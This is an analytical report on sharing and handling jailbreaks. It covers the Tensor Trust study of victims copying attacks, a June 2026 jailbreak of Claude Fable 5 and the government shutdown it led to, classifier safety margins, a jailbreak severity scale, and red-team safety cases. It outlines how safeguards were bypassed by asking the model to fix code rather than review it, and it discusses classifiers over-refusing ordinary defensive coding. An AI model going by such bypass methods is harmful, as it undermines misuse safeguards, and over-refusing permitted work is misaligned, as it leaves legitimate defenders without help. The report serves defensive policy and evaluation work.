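Sharing an attack with its target can help the target repair the weakness, but it also gives the target a working copy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured both effects in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and tries to rob other players by sending text that makes their models ignore those instructions. Players can read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. The researchers analysed all 563,349 recorded attacks from June 2023 to February 2024.

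When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. Players used only 0.03% of the comparison attacks, which were circulating among similar players at the same time but which they had not received. They reused just 0.7% of the attacks that had failed against them, so they were mostly copying what they had seen work.

Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, compared with only 0.4 points for players who had made none. Seeing an attack almost never led a player to start attacking. But copying accounted for a good deal of the damage. In 23.2% of successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker had received the same text before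 first using it.

The records also helped players defend themselves. Owners came back within a week after only 27% of breaches, but when they did, they changed the defence 78% of the time. After a change, the success rate of attacks from the same family (close rewordings of the one that had worked) fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the changed defence than against other players' defences over the same period (203 breaches, 95% confidence interval about 13 to 36 points). Many repairs were still poor. Across all the breaches that led to a change, the exact text that had broken the defence still worked in 36% of later attempts, down from 86%. Some of these players could have found the problem by retesting.

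Tensor Trust is a game that rewards players for attacking each other. A company that receives a jailbreak report has much less reason to use it against a competitor, so the results are more relevant to services that show attack logs to thousands of customers, some of whom may be attackers. The game also used 2023 models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers couldn't see which players had opened their records, and players decided for themselves when to change their defences.

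The researchers suggest several ways to keep the benefit while reducing the copying. A service could describe the technique without showing the full text, or release the text only after the customer has changed the defence. It could also let customers test their new defence against the attack without letting them copy the attack. A description might still teach the technique, and withholding the text might slow the repair, so the researchers propose experiments that randomly vary what victims see and measure both effects.

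## A worked incident: the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for every user. CNAS calls the restriction the first use of export controls against an AI model. The companies and officials involved have described much of what happened, but some of the most useful dates are still missing.

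### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. They share an underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of partners in a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, so a broad enough jailbreak of it would give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

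Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied partly on unnamed sources on both sides.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about a jailbreak its researchers have found |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours pressing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
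| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

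Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight. Access was first restored only in the United States. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in late June.

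### What the researchers found and what officials feared

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic is not paying her.

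Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked for that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

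The two descriptions are compatible because a script that checks whether a flaw has been fixed often has to attempt the attack, and running the same script against an unrepaired system demonstrates the attack. Neither account mentions a previously unknown flaw in real software or an attack on a working system.

Officials worried about what else the technique might unlock. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a harmless answer can still be alarming if it shows a way past the safeguards on a much more capable model.

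The government may also have had other evidence. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED report, says that, according to officials, the National Security Agency (NSA) had also found ways to disable the safeguards. It adds that the administration wanted proof that nobody could bypass the safeguards before it would allow a new release. No developer could supply that proof, for the reasons given in the first section.

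SiliconANGLE initially linked the order to a different finding, from UK AISI. On the day of the release, the institute's Xander Davies announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours his team had a jailbreak that obtained malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also worked for several steps of a malicious task in which the model used software tools. The order followed Amazon's calls, although judging by the published descriptions, UK AISI's finding was more serious than Amazon's, because the help was openly malicious and sometimes went beyond a single answer.

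### The case for each side

The administration's main complaint was that Anthropic had declined to act. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that a trusted partner of both the government and the company had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had repaired the weakness. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

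This position is reasonable if the jailbreak might have been broad, because Anthropic could restore a paused model within days, while nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the order contained no details. But it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In later tests, it found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,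 but through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it did not do so voluntarily. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic knew enough by then to judge the danger or start work on a fix.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the help in Amazon's report was available elsewhere, so withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from an attacker who wanted that particular help. They don't show whether the technique unlocked more, because the researchers had used known and planted flaws that a small model could also handle. Finding out would require trying the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its 30 June post doesn't describe such a test.

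Moussouris rejects the word "jailbreak" for what Amazon found. Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that the controls would do nothing to slow attackers, who can use foreign and open-weight models. She is a strong witness to the report's contents because she is one of very few outsiders who have read it. Anthropic chose her, but she also later criticised the company's repair. The open letter that she and other security professionals sent to the Commerce secretary is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, by her account, her colleagues had not read the report. They were vouching for the models' value to defenders.

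### Four categories of request and a safety margin

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
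| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably an error |

The work in Amazon's report falls under three of these rows. Repairing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that other models can find is low-risk. Writing an exploit is high-risk, even though every model Anthropic tested could write this one. A single session can move between the three without an obvious change in the user's requests. The boundary also depends on what other models can do, which a classifier cannot determine from the text of a request.

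Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. For example, suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and every dangerous request scores at least 70. If nobody tried to fool the classifier, the developer could block only requests that score 70 or more. But a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points would bring a dangerous request down from 75 to 55, and it would pass. Lowering the threshold to 45 would create a margin of 25 points, and the classifier would still block the disguised request.

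Under the stricter setting, a programmer whose harmless request scores 50 gets a refusal. If the programmer uses the jailbreak, the score falls to 30 and the request passes. The jailbreak works, but it releases only something that the developer never considered dangerous. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, in this minor group. The margin would not stop a jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points, because the dangerous request would then score 35 and pass.

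Anthropic places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, between minor jailbreaks and universal ones. It excludes some things that people call jailbreaks. For example, it does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompts, which it publishes itself. The writer of the criminal-forum post described earlier claimed to have extracted Fable 5's system prompt, but that would not by itself have counted as a cyber risk.

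### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, which issued the order, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

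The 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Someone who rewords the request or approaches the same task in another way may succeed more often. In the previous section's rapid-response experiments, even the best repair method was far less effective against altered versions of an attack. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 attempts with no successes to support the claim with 95% confidence, and more if some succeeded.

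Other jailbreaks need their own tests. In one later test, FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports.

A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. The repair therefore may not prevent a user from getting the help described in Amazon's report. Its main benefit is to stop people from using this method to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, if the method ever gave access to them.

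In return, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such tasks are the daily work of defence. She adds that large, well-connected organisations may qualify for Mythos 5, but most of those that need help will not, so they get a weaker model whenever the classifier wrongly flags their work. Her earlier prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong for the reported technique. She was right that a fix would affect honest users, but Anthropic has not published a false positive rate or said how much it rose, so nobody outside the company can tell how badly.

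### A scale for severity

Software security has a standard system for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one out of 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can eliminate a class of security problem, organisations need a shared measure of severity to decide what to fix first. In June the government and Anthropic had no such measure for jailbreaks.

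Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five bands, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
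|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
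| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total sets a minimum band, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because one answer revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because the weakness will take a long time to repair, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This discretion lets them correct a total that understates the danger, as could happen with a devastating jailbreak that scores nothing for discoverability because only one skilled team knows it.

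If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, since each assessment uses the tools available at the time.

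The rating of Amazon's technique depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. The technique would probably score high for discoverability, since Fortune (2026) printed the key words of the prompt within days. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models establishes that the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is still CJS-0. If the technique could reach abilities that only Mythos has, it might belong several bands higher. With the scale, the two sides would have known in June to investigate capability gain, but they would still have had to determine it themselves. The ban on lowering scores is only a partial check on a developer that grades its own model, because the developer can still choose a low score on each axis.

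Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a wider industry system for rating jailbreaks in November, modelled on CVSS. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The forum's members include several of Anthropic's direct competitors, so a shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose rules that suit its own results.

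### CNAS's advice to the government

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. It also recommended that the two agencies run a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what the public can safely learn.

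CNAS would judge a jailbreak's severity by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how many people can obtain it. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth. UK AISI's finding shows why measuring depth is useful, since its jailbreak at first obtained only single answers.

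The government's response would then depend on the jailbreak's severity. The mildest option is to have the developer block it. Stronger options are broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users and, finally, a public shutdown. The government can also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure systems threatened by the newly unlocked ability. In June, the government went almost directly to a public shutdown.

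Testing on other models would have been the most useful of these steps in June. Anthropic's comparison carries less weight because the company had an obvious interest in the result. If an agency had run the same comparison and added harder code, it could have given both sides an answer they trusted. But this would have taken time, and officials who feared an immediate attack might still have wanted the model offline while they waited.

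Anthropic has agreed to give designated government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It has also agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and promises to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe ones as soon as it confirms their severity.

### Timing the incident

The public record allows only rough limits for the exposure window in this case.

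| Stage | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Amazon's researchers had a working technique by the evening of 11 June | When they started, and how many hours it took |
| Noticing | Officials knew on 11 June and were pressing Anthropic early on 12 June | When Anthropic first saw the report, and whether its own monitoring had flagged the researchers' sessions |
| Closing by shutdown | Users lost access at about 10 pm on 12 June | – |
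| Closing by repair | Anthropic had the new classifier by 30 June | When the classifier first worked, and how long it took to train |
| Use by others | At least five other companies contacted officials | Whether they had found the same technique, and whether any attacker had |

For the public model, the window lasted at least about a day, from Amazon's call to the shutdown, and less than four days, because Fable 5 had been available only since 9 June. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic learned of the jailbreak from outsiders. It is now setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten this stage when the finder reports directly to the company. Such a team would not have helped here if Amazon went to the government first, as the published accounts suggest.

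If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running until the new classifier was ready, the model could have stayed exposed to the jailbreak for up to three weeks. The shutdown removed as much as two and a half weeks of that exposure, but it also left every user without the model for about as long. Other models provided the help described in Amazon's report throughout, so the shutdown added real protection only if the technique could also unlock abilities that those models lacked.

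## Deciding whether the time bought is enough

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued over a jailbreak without having agreed what level of risk would justify taking Fable 5 offline. A developer can set that level before release and then use test results to argue that the model stays below it. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, explains that a developer can make release decisions transparently if it sets thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness.

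### The claim and the attacker

In the safety case, the developer defends one claim, that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from a certain kind of misuse above a threshold T. The developer can count the harm in deaths or dollars a year. Its tests have already shown that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to help with this misuse.

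The attacker is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as an attempt once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200 for jailbreaking the strongest models is less than half that budget limit, so that result alone could not show that a novice would fail.

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

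### Turning an attack into hours

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team building the safeguards never sees these requests, so it can't train against them. If the requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to demonstrate that its safeguards treat both alike.

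A red team, a group paid to attack the system, then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword or split requests and start with the ones that look easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The developer plots the number of requests each member has fulfilled against the hours that member spent getting past the safeguards. It combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

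Bans would disrupt this test, because testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the delay bans cause in a separate ban evaluation. During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds hours to their score. A second red team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use, such as buying stolen documents. For example, if a tester searches for 30 hours and would have lost two accounts, and each replacement takes five hours, the jailbreak counts as taking 40 hours.

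Repairs cause the opposite problem. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in one afternoon, before the daily retraining. A real novice has other work to do between questions and might only be able to use a few answers a day. Experts in the safety case put this limit at three a day. The main test therefore triggers a repair after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

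If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will see too few repairs to judge how well they work. A separate patching evaluation gets more evidence from each discovery. The developer makes many edited versions of the jailbreak, gives each to a different tester and treats each as a separate "what if" case, so the result depends less on one tester's luck.

### Turning hours into expected harm

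The hours matter only if they make people give up or run out of time. The uplift model estimates this effect. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year and H the expected harm from each success. Let f(t) describe how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds. The expected harm a year is

R = aH ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Specialists estimate a, H and f. They also estimate the success curve for a world without the assistant, p_none. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate a second curve, p_pre, for the assistant without safeguards. The red team's results convert p_pre into the curve for the protected assistant, p_post. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

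p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The safeguards therefore move each point on the curve to a later date. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day and, without safeguards, reaches a 5% chance of success on day 10, after 20 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 15 days, the novice reaches 5% on day 25, and a novice who gives up on day 20 never reaches it.

The uplift is R calculated with p_post minus R calculated with p_none. The published formula for the world without the assistant contains p_pre, apparently a misprint. The conversion also needs to stop p_post from falling below p_none. Very strong safeguards would otherwise push it lower, as if the assistant had made the novice worse off, when a real novice would stop using the assistant.

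Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, although they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Among other things, they assume that the number of attempts each year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

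### A project that needs 200 answers

Suppose a harmful project needs 200 useful answers from the assistant, and a novice takes 40 hours to find each jailbreak. The developer closes each jailbreak within 24 hours, by which time the novice has gotten 20 useful answers from it. The novice therefore needs ten jailbreaks, which take 400 hours to find.

Now suppose the first jailbreak still takes 40 hours, but the novice can find each later one in 4 hours by altering the previous one. The total is 40 + 9 × 4 = 76 hours. The developer responds just as quickly in both cases.

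To estimate how these hours affect expected harm, suppose that ten people a year would complete the project if the assistant had no safeguards, each with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. Half of those remaining give up with every extra 100 hours. Without the assistant, the expected damage would be $1 million a year, and the developer has set T at an increase of $10 million.

| Safeguards | Extra hours | People who finish each year | Expected damage a year | Increase due to the assistant |
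|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | $100 million | $99 million |
| Every jailbreak takes 40 hours | 400 | 0.6 | $6 million | $5 million |
| Successors take 4 hours | 76 | 5.9 | $59 million | $58 million |

The assistant passes in the second row and fails in the third. To stay below T, the safeguards have to take up about 318 hours of the novice's time, so each jailbreak after the first has to take at least 31 hours. Whether the assistant passes therefore depends on how long these later jailbreaks take, which developers rarely publish.

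Faster repairs would help much less if attackers could find successor jailbreaks quickly. If each successor takes 40 hours to find, closing each jailbreak after 10 answers instead of 20 raises the total from 400 hours to 800. If each successor takes 4 hours, the same change raises the total only from 76 hours to 116. To reach 318 hours through faster repairs alone, the developer would then have to close each jailbreak after two answers.

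A developer can measure the successor time by letting the same testers continue after each repair. Repairs generalise imperfectly, and UK AISI's specialists often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol, even after OpenAI's fixes. A novice would need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

### Keeping the argument true after release

A safety case written before release can fail as more people attack the model and share what they find. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T. It keeps the red team working after release, for months if necessary, and lets members search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a novice could. If the evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

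The forecast has to allow for the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working overnight. The researchers simulated this with a program that starts attempts at random times. When the jailbreak is released, the program switches every unfinished attempt from the protected success curve to the unprotected one, beginning at the point the novice had reached. The risk rises gradually because most novices still have weeks or months of work to do. With the example inputs, the risk took three months to cross T.

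The month is only a placeholder. Clymer and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and say that it stands for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. What matters is that

time for the risk to reach T > time to notice + time to repair or restrict.

This is Schwartau's rule again with a different left side. Because the attacker has already got past the defense, the left side is now the time they need to do something with the answers, rather than the time the defense holds.

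The paper is inconsistent about when the month starts. A footnote includes the time needed to notice the danger, but in the formal claim the month starts when the developer identifies it. The difference can decide whether the policy works. In the simulation, a developer that took ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and another month to respond would act after the risk had crossed T.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 would have met a one-month deadline. But Clymer and colleagues say a month is too long if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days.

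The forecast must also account for attackers improving. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. A developer that assumes next month's attackers will need as many hours as last month's testers may therefore underestimate the risk.

### Where the argument could fail

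**Shared jailbreaks.** The novices in the worked example search alone. Suppose ten of them each spend 40 hours finding one jailbreak, share it with the others, and agree to use the jailbreaks one at a time. Each novice then gets 200 answers for 40 hours of searching, and about 7.6 of the ten novices finish instead of 0.6. If a stranger posts the jailbreaks publicly, the novices hardly need to search.

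Clymer and colleagues address this by letting the red team collect jailbreaks from the same places novices do. This works for public forums and open markets, but not for a private group that the testers don't know about. Their simulation of a sudden collapse covers the case where everyone gets the jailbreak at once, but it assumes that the news doesn't lead to more attempts. A widely reported jailbreak might well attract new attackers, and twice as many attempts would double the expected harm even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

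The safety case covers skilled and state actors only by claiming that the assistant wouldn't help them enough to matter, a claim that rests on expert judgement. A specialist who already knew most of the answers might need only 20 from the assistant instead of 200. One jailbreak would then be enough, so even a perfect fix the next day would come too late.

Such users exist. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published case studies were working scientists. Anthropic could not be sure whether they intended harm, so these cases are not evidence of 35 weapons projects. They still show that a developer of a model with strong biological abilities needs a separate argument about experts, with its own estimates of the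 time, money and number of answers required.

The red team may not represent real attackers, because testers may be less able or try less hard. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying bonuses for success and dropping the weakest performers. The testers would hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might not want to delay a release. The developer wouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' prompts, except through the normal repair process.

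These rules address motivation better than they address variation among novices. The safety case requires red-team members to be more competent on average than novices, but the harm may come from an unusually able or lucky novice. The developer should therefore use the full distribution of times in the calculation, not just the average. In the worked example, novices who average 400 hours could include a few who need 50, and those few would be the most likely to finish.

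The request set can be unrepresentative too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds up expected harm over the branches of an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attacker could take. A safety case for one route leaves out the others. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to harmless work, so that people who can't get help with that task probably can't get help with the others.

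When a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, the developer has no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open. It has become more pressing as assistants have turned into agents that carry out long tasks, because an attacker who needed 200 separate answers from a chatbot may need only one session with an agent. For agents, the calculation should count completed tasks, and the developer has to assume that the first successful one may be enough to cause serious harm.

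**Other models.** Attackers who fail against one assistant can "shop around" for another, as Timm and colleagues put it. The uplift model measures how much one assistant adds to existing risk, so the result depends on what the developer counts as existing. If p_none includes help from a rival's poorly protected model or a downloadable one, the new assistant appears to add little risk. That may be true, but if every company reasons this way, all of them can pass their own assessments while the total risk stays high. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could lower standards collectively. A developer can guard against this by publishing results both with and without rival models counted as existing risk.

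Clymer and colleagues leave downloadable models out of their safety case. They point to measures that would help whichever model an attacker used, such as finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. In the formula, these measures reduce the chance of success or the harm from each success, rather than adding hours.

Using a cautious estimate at every step would make the argument safer, but multiplying many such estimates could make almost any assistant look unacceptable. The researchers warn that evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The developer should therefore rerun the calculation with a high and a low value for each input. If only one input changes the decision, as the successor time does in the worked example, the developer should measure that input better.

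### GovAI's proposed standard

Companies' safety cases are hard to compare because each company chooses its own requests, testers and threshold. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations intended to allow such comparisons.

It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. It also recommends reporting how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed afterwards. A jailbroken model that gives poor answers is less dangerous, so the uplift model scores each answer against the unprotected model's.

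| | Clymer and colleagues' safety case | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that one assistant stays below a risk threshold | Judge and compare safeguards across companies |
| Attackers | Novices with less than $30,000 | Several types of threat actor |
| Result | Expected harm a year | Standard measurements, which evaluators could combine into "safeguard levels" |
| Effect on harmless users | Outside the calculation | False positive rates and special access for vetted researchers |
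| Changes over time | Continued red-teaming, a forecast and a deadline | Stricter requirements as capability grows, and reassessment after new findings |

GovAI asks for a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have weaker safeguards on one platform than on another. Separate judgements would catch a mistake that the safety case could miss, which is applying test results from one platform to another. If the developer tests its public chatbot and then relaxes the classifiers for approved researchers, the measured hours no longer apply to anyone who gets hold of a researcher's account. GovAI recommends extra oversight wherever a company relaxes restrictions like this.

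The two approaches would work well together. GovAI observes that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model and do not cover every other layer, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The ban and patching evaluations can measure some of these layers in hours. Shared benchmarks, in turn, would let outsiders check a company's own estimates. But GovAI's framework for the full set of safeguards is preliminary, and a government still couldn't tell from a safeguard level how much harm to expect.

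### When to restrict or withdraw a model

A calculation is useful only if its result leads to action. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and the policies METR originally studied all used capability thresholds. However, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance, and it is unclear who makes the final decision.

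The wording of a threshold can also leave too much room for interpretation. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to a model that can "significantly help" certain attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 to be below this threshold, although that model and many others already provide "significant help" if the phrase is read literally.

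SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials "improvised" when they came to doubt Fable 5's safeguards. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) similarly recommends linking each capability threshold to a named response. Short of withdrawing the model completely, a developer can switch off one ability, send risky requests to a weaker model or limit access to vetted users. It can also restrict access from the start. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google initially withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public.

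The worked example and its weaknesses suggest the following conditions.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The forecast shows risk crossing T before the developer can finish a repair | Restrict the dangerous ability before the crossing date |
| A universal jailbreak works, and the fastest route to severe harm is shorter than the repair | Restrict the ability immediately; withdraw the model if the developer can't isolate that ability |
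| Successor jailbreaks take less time than the safety case assumed | Recalculate within days, and restrict access if the result exceeds T |
| Replacement accounts become much cheaper or quicker to get | Require stronger identity checks for the riskiest abilities, then repeat the ban evaluation |
| Monitoring or the repair process stops working | Use stricter classifiers at once; restrict access if the fault lasts longer than a fixed number of hours |
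| Skilled attackers outside the threat model are getting useful help | Suspend their accounts, and limit the ability to vetted users until a separate safety case covers such attackers |
| One answer or one agent session could be enough for severe harm | Do not offer the ability to unvetted users |
| The evaluation has expired, or the model or its safeguards have changed | Retest by a set date, and restrict the riskiest abilities if the developer misses it |

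Each row needs a named person with the authority to act without the sales department's approval. The developer should also rehearse the response before release, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the team may discover during an emergency that it can't switch off a single ability without switching off the whole model.

The rules also have to state what evidence would restore access. Requiring proof of perfect safeguards, as officials reportedly wanted for Fable 5, is too strict. A workable test would require that independent testers have failed to reopen the jailbreak with new variants, and that the recalculated risk is below T even if attackers find successor jailbreaks as quickly as those testers did.
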